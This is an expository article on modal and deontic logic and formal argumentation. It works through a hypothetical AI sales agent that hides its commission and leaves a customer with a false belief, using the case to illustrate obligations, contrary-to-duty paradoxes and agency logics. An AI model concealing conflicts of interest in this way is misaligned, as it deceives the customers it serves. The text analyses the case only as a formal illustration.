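# Modal logic and formal argumentation for reasoning about AI agents' obligations, beliefs and manipulation

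## Possible worlds, operators and what a proof about an agent means

Modal logic studies reasoning with expressions that qualify a whole statement, such as "necessarily", "it is obligatory that" and "the customer believes that". Propositional logic cannot handle these expressions, because in it the truth of a compound sentence depends only on the truth of its parts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic*, "dogs are dogs" and "dogs are pets" are both true, but only the first is necessarily true. Computer scientists took up modal logic because artificial agents raise the same kind of question. Someone who runs an automated sales agent may want to know what it has to disclose, what it knows about a customer, and whether it has deceived anyone. Once someone writes such a question as a formula, a person can try to prove an answer and a computer can check one.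 Formal argumentation, a younger related field, deals with conflicting rules and reasons.

Most of these tools are older than the AI agents they are now used to reason about. McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction* dates deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission) as an academic discipline to a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright. Von Wright's work that year also began the formal logic of knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) then interpreted that logic through possible worlds. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung introduced the argumentation framework, a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which. *Formal Argumentation and Modal Logic* (Chesñevar, Dix and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is the same mathematical object modal logicians already had, a collection of points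 with arrows between them. Machine ethics, the attempt to give machines moral rules, took shape in the 2000s. The artificial-intelligence society AAAI (2005) published the papers of a symposium on it, including one about "mechanized deontic logic", and Anderson and Anderson's *The status of machine ethics* (2007) still described the field as newly emerging.

### A sales agent and a customer

In an invented example, agent i is an automated sales agent for a phone company and earns a commission whenever it sells the premium plan. Customer j is thinking of buying. Let d stand for "i has told j about the commission" and s for "the premium plan suits j's needs". Each statement can be true or false, so there are four combinations.

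| World | d (commission disclosed) | s (plan suits j) |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | true | true |
| w₂ | true | false |
| w₃ | false | true |
| w₄ | false | false |

Each row is a possible world, a way things could be that fixes at least whether d and s are true. Suppose w₄ is the actual world, so the agent has not disclosed its commission and the plan is wrong for j.

A modal operator is a symbol that goes in front of a statement. O d means "d is obligatory", Kⱼ s means "j knows that s", and Bⱼ s means "j believes that s". Each operator has its own accessibility relation, which can be pictured as a set of arrows from each world to the worlds that are relevant there. For obligation, the arrows lead to the worlds that are acceptable under the rules. For j's knowledge, they lead to the worlds that j cannot rule out, and for j's belief, to the worlds that fit what j believes. Here are the arrows for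 the sales case, with i's knowledge added.

| From | O | Kⱼ | Bⱼ | Kᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | w₁, w₂ | w₁, w₂ | w₁, w₂ | w₁ |
| w₂ | w₁, w₂ | w₁, w₂ | w₁, w₂ | w₂ |
| w₃ | w₁, w₂ | w₃, w₄ | w₃ | w₃ |
| w₄ | w₁, w₂ | w₃, w₄ | w₃ | w₄ |

The same truth rule applies to every operator. If □ stands for any one of them, □p is true at a world w exactly when p is true at every world that an arrow from w reaches. The symbols ¬, ∧ and → mean "not", "and" and "if … then".

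The only rule in force requires i to disclose its commission, so the acceptable worlds are w₁ and w₂. The obligation (O) arrows from w₄ lead to those two worlds, and d is true at both, so O d is true at w₄. O s is false there because s fails at w₂, and O ¬s is false because s holds at w₁. The disclosure rule therefore neither requires nor forbids a plan that suits the customer. A modeller who also wants to require a suitable plan has to remove w₂ from the acceptable worlds.

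The customer, j, can read the chat and tell whether i has disclosed anything, but cannot judge the plan. At w₄, j cannot rule out either w₃ or w₄. Since d is false at both, Kⱼ ¬d is true, meaning j knows that i has disclosed nothing. Since s is true at one and false at the other, j knows neither s nor ¬s.

The result is different for belief, because the sales talk has persuaded j. The only Bⱼ arrow from w₄ leads to w₃, where the plan is good. So Bⱼ s is true at w₄ although s is false there, which means the customer has a false belief.

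Operators can also be nested. The agent i has j's usage data and can tell all four worlds apart, so each of its arrows leads from a world back to itself. At w₄, then, Kᵢ(¬s ∧ Bⱼ s) is true, which means i knows that the plan is wrong for j and that j believes otherwise. This resembles deception but doesn't establish it, because the model doesn't record whether i did anything to produce j's belief. To express that, the language needs operators for action.

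The mainstream approach is to read the formula O d as a description of what some set of rules requires, such as "Under the company's rules, i ought to disclose." *Deontic Logic* (Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues, 2013) calls such a description a normative proposition. It can be true or false, whereas a command such as "Disclose your commission!" is neither. O d can therefore be true even when the rules are terrible.

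### Five axioms and their arrows

An axiom is a pattern of formula that a logic accepts without proof. Logicians choose among a handful of them, and each choice amounts to a restriction on the arrows. The names are historical accidents. (The axiom K has nothing to do with the knowledge operator K, unfortunately, and some authors write M for T.)

| Axiom | Formula | Read with □ as "the agent knows" | Condition on the arrows | Usual for |
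|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | □(p → q) → (□p → □q) | An agent that knows "if p then q", and knows p, knows q | None | O, K, B |
| D | □p → ¬□¬p | An agent that knows p does not also know not-p | Serial: at least one arrow leaves every world | O, K, B |
| T | □p → p | If an agent knows p, p is true | Reflexive: every world has an arrow to itself | K |
| 4 | □p → □□p | An agent that knows p knows that it knows p | Transitive: if x leads to y and y to z, then x leads to z | K, B |
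| 5 | ¬□p → □¬□p | An agent that does not know p knows that it does not | Euclidean: if x leads to y and to z, then y leads to z | K, B |

Axiom K holds however the arrows are arranged, because if p and "if p then q" are both true at every world the arrows reach, q is true at all of them too. Anyone who uses possible worlds in this way therefore accepts K, along with its awkward consequence that agents know everything that follows from what they know.

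The operators differ on whether they satisfy T, the axiom □p → p. Suppose every world has an arrow to itself. If p is true at every world that the arrows from w reach, then p is true at w, because w is one of those worlds. Now suppose some world w has no arrow to itself, and make p true everywhere except at w. Every arrow from w leads to a different world, so □p is true at w while p is false there. T therefore holds on exactly the reflexive arrangements of arrows.

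For knowledge, the self-arrow is hard to reject, because however little j knows, none of j's information rules out the actual world. For belief, it would make j infallible. In the sales case, j can be wrong at w₄ only because w₄ has no self-arrow. For obligation, T would mean that whatever ought to happen does happen. But agents break rules, and at w₄ O d is true while d is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) treats this as the obvious point where obligation differs from necessity.

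Obligation gets D instead, which requires at least one O arrow from every world. Suppose a regulator orders i to disclose its commission and i's employer forbids the disclosure. No world satisfies both orders, so there are no acceptable worlds and no O arrows. A statement is obligatory if it is true at every world the arrows reach. Without arrows, there is no world where a statement could fail this test, so every statement becomes obligatory, including contradictions. D rules out such models.

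Adding K and D to propositional logic gives standard deontic logic, in which contradictory obligations are impossible. Most deontic logicians accept D, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on modal logic. Broersen and colleagues think that ruling out conflicts made the first systems unsuitable for analysing how people reason with norms, and they call the name "standard" a misnomer. Their complaint seems right for a real sales agent that answers to a regulator, an employer and a customer, because D prevents explosion only by making conflicts between obligations impossible to describe.

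When the operator is knowledge or belief, axioms 4 and 5 concern an agent's access to its own mind, and philosophers dispute both. A chapter titled *Deontic Logic* on Gabriel Uzquiano's website explains that when the operator is obligation, the two axioms together hold the system of norms constant from world to world, which is implausible for most familiar obligations; companies, for example, change their rules.

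### Validity, proof and model checking

A model's frame consists of its worlds and arrows, without the record of which statements are true where. A formula is valid on a class of frames if it is true at every world of every model that can be built on those frames. The formula O d → O O d is true throughout the sales model because the same disclosure rule is in force at all four worlds. But it is not valid on serial frames in general, since a different model could include an acceptable world where the company has dropped the rule.

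Logicians work with proofs because there are infinitely many models and nobody can inspect them all. A proof system consists of axioms and rules for deriving new formulas from old ones. Modal logics of this family have two main rules. The first derives q from p and p → q. The second says that if p is a theorem, so is □p. A proof system is sound if it proves only valid formulas, and complete if it proves all of them. Standard deontic logic is sound and complete for serial frames. The system with K, T and 5, called S5, is sound and complete for frames whose arrows divide the worlds into groups, where the agent cannot tell apart the worlds within a group, as in the Kⱼ column above.

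If a logic is sound, a single counterexample to a formula shows that the formula has no proof. For example, O d → d is false at w₄, so standard deontic logic cannot prove it. If the logic is also complete, its axioms can prove every formula that is true in every model of the class.

Model checking is more modest. A computer tests whether one formula holds in one model, working from the inside of the formula outwards. To check Kᵢ Bⱼ s in the sales case, it first marks the worlds where s is true, which are w₁ and w₃. It then marks the worlds from which every Bⱼ arrow ends at a marked world. These are w₃ and w₄, because w₁ and w₂ each have a Bⱼ arrow to w₂, where s is false. Last, it marks the worlds from which every Kᵢ arrow ends in that set, which are again w₃ and w₄. The formula holds because the actual world, w₄, is among them. Chesñevar and colleagues do something similar by hand for an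 agent that has to buy medicine. Their worlds are states of the system and their arrows are actions, and following the arrows shows that three sequences of actions reach the pharmacy. Software does this for models far too large to draw.

### What the proof is about

People who say they have proved something about an AI agent may mean different things. "Standard deontic logic is sound and complete for serial frames" is a theorem about a logic, not about any agent. "Kᵢ(¬s ∧ Bⱼ s) holds at w₄" is a fact about one model, and anyone can check it using the two tables. "The phone company's sales agent knew that the plan was wrong for this customer" is a claim about a real system. Establishing it requires evidence about that system, such as its logs, data and behaviour, and a reason to think that the model describes the system.

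An early proposal in machine ethics shows how much depends on that last step. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that robots perform only actions that are provably permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. Its example has two robots on night duty in an intensive care unit. The first could switch off a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people, and the second could delay an expensive painkiller to save money. The paper tests whether each of four candidate ethical codes provably leads to the best outcome, in which neither robot does harm. The proof succeeds only for the code that binds both robots. One of the other three requires the second robot to deliver the drug but places no demand on the first, so it does not rule out the killing.

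The proof, however, relies on an explicit premise that the robots fulfil every obligation of a certain stringent kind. Given this premise, "the robot keeps life support on" follows immediately from "the robot ought to keep life support on". Without it, the code establishes only what the robots ought to do. No deontic logic can make the premise true of a machine with a bug in its control software.

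Bringsjord and colleagues prefer proof to testing because a robot can pass every trial and still fail the next time. They are right about that, but a proof is about formulas that may not match the machine, and engineers mostly discover a mismatch by examining and testing the machine. The method helps locate mistakes because it keeps the ethical code separate from general truths about time and action and from facts about the particular setting, such as the hospital's floor plan. A proof can fail to describe the world because the code is bad or because the floor plan is out of date, and these problems need different repairs.

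The sales model depends on similar premises. The Kⱼ arrows never connect a world where d is true with one where it is false, so whenever i discloses its commission, j knows about it. This follows from the assumption that j reads the chat, not from the logic alone, and it fails if i puts the disclosure in a footnote that j never opens. The Kᵢ arrows require a stronger assumption, that i knows whether the plan suits j because it has the usage data. That might be reasonable if i is a database query. If i runs on a large neural network, we also need an account of what about the network would make Kᵢ ¬s true, which the rule for evaluating □ does not provide.

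## Writing down obligations

The sales model so far contains one rule, that i must disclose its commission, and standard deontic logic handles this easily. Real rule books also contain exceptions, duties that begin only after an agent has broken a rule, and sometimes pairs of demands that no agent could meet together. The choice of logic depends mostly on which of these a modeller must handle.

For obligation, axiom K is O(p → q) → (O p → O q) and axiom D is O p → ¬O ¬p. Permission and prohibition need no new symbols, because "p is permitted" can be written as ¬O ¬p and "p is forbidden" as O ¬p.

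Two derived principles, inheritance and aggregation, cause most of the problems below. By inheritance, if p logically implies q, then O p implies O q. This holds because p → q is then a theorem, so O(p → q) is one too, and O p → O q follows by K. By aggregation, O p and O q together imply O(p ∧ q).

### A contradiction from four reasonable sentences

In 1963 Roderick Chisholm described a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. His duty not to tell them is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that arises because another obligation has been violated.

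The sales agent can get into the same position. Let r stand for "i sends j a correction", meaning a later message that admits to the commission i left out. The company wants i to disclose the commission, and it wants no correction if i has disclosed, since a correction would then only confuse the customer. If i has not disclosed, it must send a correction, and in this case i does not disclose.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
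|---|---|---|
| 1 | O d | Premise: i must disclose |
| 2 | O(d → ¬r) | Premise: it ought to be that if i discloses, it sends no correction |
| 3 | ¬d → O r | Premise: if i does not disclose, it must send a correction |
| 4 | ¬d | Premise: i does not disclose |
| 5 | O d → O ¬r | Line 2 and axiom K |
| 6 | O ¬r | Lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O r | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | ¬O ¬r | Line 7 and axiom D |

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other, though there is nothing wrong with the company's policy.

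The translation puts O outside the conditional in line 2 and inside it in line 3, but making the two lines match doesn't solve the problem. Changing line 3 to O(¬d → r) removes the contradiction, but it also removes the content of the rule, because O(¬d → r) already follows from O d by inheritance. So does O(¬d → "i wipes the chat log"). If line 2 becomes d → O ¬r instead, it follows from ¬d alone, whatever the company wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is almost universally accepted that Chisholm was right and that standard deontic logic cannot express a duty of this kind.

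Giving up axiom D is no better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* works through a similar case about a broken promise and an apology. Without D, O r and O ¬r can both hold, but aggregation and inheritance then make everything obligatory. A further problem, the pragmatic oddity, arises even without this conflict. O d and O r together imply O(d ∧ r), so i ought to disclose its commission and also send a correction for not having disclosed it.

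That oddity also spoils a cleverer repair, which puts a necessity operator in front of both conditionals: □(d → O ¬r) and □(¬d → O r). *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) shows that this version is consistent and has no redundant sentences. But i has not disclosed, so O d and O r both hold, and i both discloses and issues a correction in every acceptable world. None of these worlds matches the company's actual ideal, which is disclosure with no correction.

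This problem arises because standard deontic logic only sorts worlds into acceptable and unacceptable. Once i has kept quiet, it is in an unacceptable world, and the logic cannot rank some unacceptable worlds above others.

Duties of this kind are common in law. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) mentions one in the GDPR, the European data-protection regulation, which requires lawful processing of personal data and the erasure of any data processed unlawfully. The EU AI Act contains similar ones.

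### Ranking the worlds

Bengt Hansson proposed in 1969 to rank worlds from better to worse. O(q|p), "q is obligatory given p", is then true exactly when q holds at all the best worlds where p holds. An unconditional obligation O q is shorthand for O(q|⊤), where ⊤ is any statement that is always true. Every world must rank at least as good as itself, the ranking must be transitive, and if there are any worlds where p holds, there must be a best one among them.

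For the sales case the modeller can rank the four combinations of d and r like this.

| World | d (commission disclosed) | r (correction sent) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | true | false | best |
| v₂ | true | true | second |
| v₃ | false | true | third |
| v₄ | false | false | worst |

O(d|⊤) holds because d is true at v₁, the best of all four worlds, so i ought to disclose. O(r|¬d) holds because r is true at v₃, which is better than v₄, the only other world where d is false. O(¬r|d) holds because r is false at v₁, which is better than v₂, the only other world where d is true. All three obligations still hold if the actual world is v₄. They are also independent. Swapping v₃ and v₄ in the ranking makes only O(r|¬d) false, and swapping v₁ and v₂ makes only O(¬r|d) false.

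The method extends to longer chains. If i must refund the customer when it has neither disclosed nor corrected, the modeller splits v₄ into a world with a refund and a worse world without one.

However, the company's rules don't determine the whole ranking. They leave open whether a pointless correction (v₂) is better than an omission that i later repairs (v₃). With the ranking above, O(d|r) holds, but if v₂ and v₃ are swapped, O(¬d|r) holds instead. A modeller who doesn't want to decide can leave the two worlds incomparable. Logicians get a family of logics by varying such conditions on the ranking, and *Dyadic obligations* (2024) gives a method for finding proofs and countermodels in system E, the weakest known member.

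### From a conditional duty to a plain one

The repair has a drawback. Suppose a supervisor sees that i has not disclosed and wants to know whether it must now send a correction. O(r|¬d) and ¬d are both true, but O(r|⊤) is false because r is false at v₁, the best world overall. O(¬r|⊤) is true, even at v₄. It means that ideally i would send no correction. If a compliance dashboard displayed this formula as an instruction, an agent that followed it would not send the correction it now owes.

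Factual detachment lets us infer O q from p and O(q|p), while deontic detachment lets us infer it from O p and O(q|p). In the sales case, factual detachment gives O r and deontic detachment gives O ¬r, so a logic that accepts both without restriction brings back Chisholm's contradiction. Hansson's ranking supports deontic detachment. If the best worlds overall are all d-worlds, they are also the best d-worlds, so ¬r holds at them by O(¬r|d).

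Other logicians prefer factual detachment. They treat "if i does not disclose, it must send a correction" as an ordinary conditional (though not the → of propositional logic) whose second half is a plain obligation. That gives the supervisor an answer, but perhaps too early. If i is still chatting with j and isn't going to mention the commission, it ought to mention it rather than start drafting the correction.

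A common compromise allows factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. While the chat is open, ¬d is at most a prediction, and i's duty is to disclose. Once j has signed, ¬d is settled and i must send the correction. Pigozzi and van der Torre describe a model in which each settled fact removes worlds. After the sale closes, v₁ and v₂ disappear, v₃ becomes the best remaining world, and O(r|⊤) is true.

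The formula O(d|⊤) is now false because no d-world remains. A system that has to report that agent i broke a rule must therefore keep the earlier model or attach times to its obligations.

Logicians also disagree about what counts as settled. José Carmo and Andrew Jones derive "actual" obligations from what is fixed given the agent's decisions, and "ideal" obligations from what would be fixed whatever the agent decided. On their account, an agent that has decided not to disclose has an actual obligation to send a correction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this lets an agent escape an obligation too easily, by resolving not to fulfil it. The objection seems especially strong for software. If a developer ships i without a disclosure step, nobody should treat ¬d as settled while the developer can still add one.

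### Ross's letter and Forrester's murderer

Two other well-known paradoxes come from inheritance. Alf Ross noticed in 1941 that "it is obligatory to mail the letter" implies "it is obligatory to mail the letter or burn it". In the sales case, O d implies O(d ∨ x), where x stands for "i deletes the chat log" and ∨ for "or". So an agent that says nothing and deletes the log has fulfilled one of its obligations. Ranking the worlds doesn't prevent this, because if the best worlds are all d-worlds, they are all (d ∨ x)-worlds too.

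Defenders of inheritance reply that the conclusion is true but misleading. Nobody who knows that i must disclose would say only that it must disclose or delete the log, so the sentence suggests a choice that does not follow in the logic. This seems right, since O(d ∨ x) does not permit deletion, and if O ¬x is also in force, deletion is still a violation. The practical danger is in software that scores an agent by the obligations it has fulfilled, which should count only the rules that somebody wrote down. Some logicians instead reject inheritance, which blocks the paradox but also blocks the step from "i must disclose the commission and the cancellation fee" to "i must disclose the commission", unless the logic restores such steps some other way.

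James Forrester's paradox of gentle murder (1984) is harder to dismiss. Its premises are that Smith should not kill Jones, that if Smith does kill Jones he should do it gently, and that Smith kills Jones. *Two-Phase Deontic Logic* sets out the derivation, with k for the killing and g for the gentle killing. The premises become O ¬k, k → O g and k. The second and third give O g. Killing gently implies killing, so inheritance gives O k, which means that Smith is obliged to kill Jones and contradicts O ¬k. A rule such as "if i phones a customer after nine at night, it must keep the call short" has the same structure, because making a short call implies making a call.

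Walter Sinnott-Armstrong replied in 1985 that the formula gives the obligation too wide a scope. Because the instruction concerns how the killing is done, it should read "there is a killing, and it ought to be gentle", where "ought" covers only the gentleness. Then no obligatory statement implies a killing, so inheritance cannot make the killing obligatory. The reply looks correct for this sentence, but it requires a language that can refer to an event and to its properties separately. In propositional logic g is a single letter, so a modeller cannot separate the killing from its gentleness.

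Ranking worlds blocks the derivation without referring to events. The best worlds contain no killing, the next best contain a gentle one, and the worst contain a brutal one. So O(¬k|⊤) and O(g|k) are both true. Applying inheritance to O(g|k) yields only O(k|k), "if there is a killing, there ought to be a killing", which is trivially true and harmless. As long as Smith can still refrain, the killing isn't settled, so O g does not follow.

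### Conflicts that nobody can resolve

Axiom D rules out any model in which a regulator requires i to disclose and i's employer forbids it. Before dropping D, a modeller should check whether the case is really a dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who has promised to meet someone for lunch and whose child is choking. The two obligations conflict, but the obligation to help the child plainly overrides the promise. Similarly, if the regulator outranks the employer, the modeller needs a logic that ranks obligations by priority, not one that tolerates contradictions.

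Several kinds of logic prevent an unresolved conflict between obligations from making everything obligatory. Some drop aggregation, some weaken inheritance, and paraconsistent logics change negation so that a contradiction no longer implies everything. *Swap Kripke models for deontic LFIs* (2025) applies paraconsistent logics to Sophie's dilemma, in which a mother must choose which of her children will live, and finds that everything becomes obligatory again if prohibition uses classical negation.

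All these logics risk being too weak. Suppose that, besides the conflict about disclosure, i must record the call, and that it ought to be that if i records the call, it tells j so. Then i should tell j about the recording, which has nothing to do with commissions. But the inference uses aggregation, inheritance and ordinary reasoning with "if", so each of the three remedies can block it. Adaptive logics are designed to avoid this by suspending a principle only for the obligations that are in conflict.

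Another approach builds the ranking from the written rules, and it handles this example well. One world is at least as good as another if it breaks only rules that the other also breaks. Worlds with disclosure break the employer's rule and worlds without it break the regulator's, so neither kind is better. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) discusses a truth condition that earlier logicians proposed for such rankings. O q is true if, for some q-world, every world at least as good as it is also a q-world. This makes both O d and O ¬d true. An unrelated statement does not become obligatory, because every world where it is true has an equally good one where it is false. i's duty to tell j about the recording remains, because i tells j in every world that breaks only the employer's rule.

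### Input/output logic

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, also starts from a list of rules, but it treats them as basic and does not use possible worlds. A rule is a pair (a, x), read as "if a, then x is obligatory", and is neither true nor false. The logic is a procedure that takes facts as input and returns obligations as output.

The simplest version, out₁, collects everything that follows logically from the facts, finds the rules whose conditions are in that collection, and returns the conclusions of those rules with all their logical consequences. A second version, out₂, adds reasoning by cases. Suppose i must hand the chat to a human if j is a minor and, under a separate rule, if j is in debt. If i knows that at least one of these conditions is true but not which, out₂ returns the duty to hand over the chat, but out₁ does not. A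 third, out₃, feeds obligations back in as if they were facts, so that one rule can trigger another, and out₄ allows both this chaining and reasoning by cases.

The table lists the main obligations that follow from the company's three rules, (⊤, d), (d, ¬r) and (¬d, r). Its last column adds a safeguard, which is explained below the table.

| Facts | out₁ | out₃ | out₃ with the consistency check |
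|---|---|---|---|
| none | d | d, ¬r | d, ¬r |
| i discloses (d) | d, ¬r | d, ¬r | d, ¬r |
| i does not disclose (¬d) | d, r | everything | r |

In the bottom row, out₁ produces the pragmatic oddity, and out₃ reaches a contradiction because it adds the obligation d to the fact ¬d. The safeguard is to take the largest sets of rules whose output is consistent with the facts, and keep only the obligations that all those sets produce. Given ¬d, this removes the rule (⊤, d), keeps the other two, and produces r. Pigozzi and van der Torre apply this method to Chisholm's own example and get the intuitive answer, that the man must not tell his neighbours he is coming. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) similarly requires the obligations a rule produces to be consistent with the facts.

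The check removes the obligation that i broke, so a compliance officer who looks only at the last column will miss the violation. A program can easily find it by comparing the facts directly with (⊤, d), which is still on the list.

Chaining is risky when the duties belong to different agents. In an example that Makinson discusses, John owes Peter $1,000 and must pay him, and if John pays, Peter must write a receipt. Under out₃, Peter owes John a receipt before John has paid.

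A more serious limitation is that an obligation in this framework is the output of a procedure, not a formula, so it is unclear how to put one inside another operator, as in "j believes that i must disclose its commission". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the framework's main weaknesses, and it matters for studying deception and obligation together.

### Exceptions and compensation

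An exception resembles a breach because in both cases an agent does something that a general rule forbids. But an agent that uses an exception has done nothing wrong, whereas the gentle murderer has committed a breach. *Session 3*, a Ruhr University Bochum teaching page on normative conditionals, lists the ability to tell the two apart as a requirement for a deontic logic.

A simple ranking of worlds handles exceptions badly. Suppose i must not offer discounts, but must offer one if j is a student. Then the best worlds contain no discounts, but the best worlds where j is a student contain a discount. So j is not a student in any of the best worlds, which implies that j ought not to be a student. John Horty made this objection using a rule of etiquette against eating with one's fingers, which has an exception for asparagus.

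Parent answers Horty by adding a second ranking of worlds, based on how normal they are. He evaluates obligations at the most normal worlds that fit the condition, and he does not count a rule as broken when a more specific rule overrides it. A world where a student gets a discount is then as good as a world with no student and no discount, so the absurd conclusion no longer follows, but the general ban on discounts remains.

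Parent also uses a test from Yao-Hua Tan and van der Torre for telling an exception from a duty that follows a breach. One rule can override another only if their conclusions conflict, the overriding rule has a more specific condition, and an agent could obey the general rule while that condition holds. The asparagus rule can be an exception because someone eating asparagus can still keep their fingers off it, but "kill gently" cannot, since any killing breaks the rule against killing.

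Defeasible deontic logic builds exceptions into the rules. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros et al., 2026) uses it to control a simulated robot arm. In its definition, a theory consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation, written >, that records which rule beats which. Strict rules always apply. A defeasible rule supports its conclusion unless another applicable rule defeats it. A rule's conclusion may also be a chain joined by the symbol ⊗, in which each item compensates for a failure to fulfil the one before it. In the robot's rules, one rule puts the centre cell of a grid off limits, and a superior rule permits it when there is a green sign. Another rule requires the arm to keep its cube out of the centre or, failing that, to move it out again.

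Here is a version for the sales agent. In it, f stands for "i refunds the customer", and "waiver" means that j is a business that has given up its right to disclosure in writing. ⇒O introduces an obligation and ⇒P a permission.

- Rule 1: sale ⇒O d ⊗ r ⊗ f
- Rule 2: waiver ⇒P ¬d
- Rule 2 > Rule 1

| Facts | Result |
|---|---|
| sale | i must disclose |
| sale, ¬d | i has broken its first duty and must send a correction |
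| sale, ¬d, ¬r | i has broken both duties and must refund the customer |
| sale, waiver, ¬d | i may stay silent and owes nothing |

The second and fourth rows show the difference between a breach and an exception. In both, i does not disclose its commission, but in the fourth Rule 2 defeats Rule 1, so i has no duty to disclose and no compensation is due.

How a modeller writes the compensation can change the outcome. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot's cottage regulations, which Pigozzi and van der Torre use as a test case, forbid a fence around a cottage, require any fence to be white, and require a fence if the cottage is close to a cliff. If the modeller uses ⊗ to make whiteness the compensation for violating the ban, a fence beside a cliff can be any colour, because the cliff rule defeats the ban and leaves no violation to compensate for. If whiteness is a separate rule for all fences, the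 cliff-side fence must be white too. The English text allows both readings, so the modeller has to choose between them.

When the regulator's rule and the employer's rule both apply in a defeasible theory and neither is superior, the usual definition blocks both conclusions, so i has no obligation about disclosure. This result is consistent, but it may surprise people, and few regulators would be happy with it. The superiority relation therefore needs as much attention as the rules themselves. Formal argumentation offers other ways to settle such conflicts.

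### Which logic for which rules

| Rule set | Suitable logic | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A few compatible rules, with no duties that depend on a breach | Standard deontic logic | Adding one contrary-to-duty rule can make the whole set inconsistent |
| Rules with fallback duties, in a model that also covers belief or action | Dyadic logic with a ranking of worlds | Plain duties follow only from settled conditions, and exceptions need a second ranking |
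| A long written code that people often amend | Input/output logic with the consistency check | Obligations do not fit easily inside other operators |
| Statutes or contracts with exceptions, priorities and penalties | Defeasible deontic logic | Conflicts without a stated priority can cancel both duties |

The boundaries are less sharp than they look in the table. Parent considers rankings better for breaches and explicit rules better for exceptions, but proves that the two can give the same results. The ranking orders worlds by which obligations on a list they break (ignoring those that a more specific obligation overrides), and O(q|p) is evaluated at the best p-worlds. This gives the same output as input/output logic with cases, chaining and the consistency check, provided that the modeller first writes each exception into the condition of the rule it overrides and lets the facts reappear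 in the output.

Defeasible deontic logic is probably the best way to express the company's rules for the sales agent, because people who write sales regulations think in terms of exceptions and penalties. But representing whether j knows that i owes a correction requires a possible-worlds model. A modeller can use both, first deriving from the rules what i must do in each situation, then using those obligations to decide which worlds count as acceptable.

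## Saying which agent must act

The formula O d means that disclosure ought to happen, but it doesn't name the agent that has to disclose. This matters little as long as only i can disclose. Suppose, though, that k stands for "j learns about the commission". For k to become true, i has to mention the commission in the terms it sends, and j has to read them. If O k holds and j never finds out, a regulator cannot tell from the formula whether i or j is at fault.

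English blurs the same distinction. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 10* (2019), a page of lecture notes, gives the example "Albert ought to win the medal". The sentence can mean that Albert deserves the medal after training so hard, or that Albert had better train hard because the team needs it. Albert has a duty only on the second reading.

### Choices as sets of futures

STIT logic (short for "seeing to it that") represents agents explicitly. According to van Berkel's *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (2023), Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff developed it in 1988. The logic treats time as a tree that branches towards the future. A moment is a point on the tree, and a history is a complete path through the tree. An agent's choice rules out some histories, and the logic represents the choice as the set of histories that remain possible. The choices available to an agent at a moment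 partition the histories through that moment, so each history belongs to exactly one choice.

In the sales case, suppose i and j choose at the same moment. Agent i either mentions the commission in the terms or leaves it out, and agent j either reads the terms or ignores them. The last column lists an invented value for each history.

| History | i's choice | j's choice | d (commission disclosed) | k (j learns of it) | Value |
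|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | disclose | read | true | true | 10 |
| h₂ | disclose | ignore | true | false | 3 |
| h₃ | stay silent | read | false | false | 4 |
| h₄ | stay silent | ignore | false | false | 1 |

The formula [i]p means "i sees to it that p". It is true at a history if p is true at every history in the choice that i makes there. At h₁, [i]d is true because d holds at both h₁ and h₂. Agent j learns about the commission at h₁, so k is true there, but [i]k is false because i's choice leaves open whether j reads the terms. Together, the two agents see to it that k, because their joint choice leaves only h₁.

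From here on, □p has a narrower meaning than before. It means that p is settled, i.e. true on every history passing through the current moment. ◇p means that p is true on at least one of those histories, so "i can see to it that p" is written ◇[i]p.

The STIT operator follows the usual truth rule for modal operators, with arrows that link all the histories within one choice. These arrows divide the histories into groups, so STIT has the same logic, S5, that many logicians use for knowledge. If i sees to it that p, then p is true. But i also sees to it that two and two make four, because that is true whatever i chooses. The deliberative STIT operator, written [i dstit]p, excludes such cases by also requiring that p is not settled, meaning that p could have turned out false. Despite the operator's name, i need not have thought about p or wanted it.

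### The gambler

In *Agency and deontic logic*, Horty (2001) argued that it is a mistake to write "i ought to see to it that p" in the obvious way, as O[i]p. That formula means "it ought to be that i sees to it that p", with O evaluated over the best histories. Pigozzi and van der Torre set out his main example, in which an agent with five dollars can gamble, ending up with ten or nothing, or refrain and keep the five. Let g stand for "the agent gambles".

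| Choice | If the bet would win | If the bet would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 10 | 0 |
| Refrain | 5 | 5 |

The agent gambles in the best history, the one worth 10, so O[i]g is true, and on the obvious translation the agent ought to gamble. But the story doesn't support this conclusion, because it doesn't give the odds. The translation goes wrong because it ranks histories, and the agent can only pick a choice, not a single history. A choice may contain both good and bad histories.

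Horty therefore ranks choices. One choice is at least as good as another if each of its histories is worth at least as much as every history of the other, and it is strictly better if the reverse doesn't also hold. Neither gambling nor refraining is at least as good as the other, because gambling can yield 0 or 10 while refraining yields 5. A choice is optimal if no available choice is strictly better, so both are optimal here. The formula ⊙[i]p, "i ought to see to it that p", is true when every optimal choice guarantees p, so the gambler has no obligation to gamble or to refrain.

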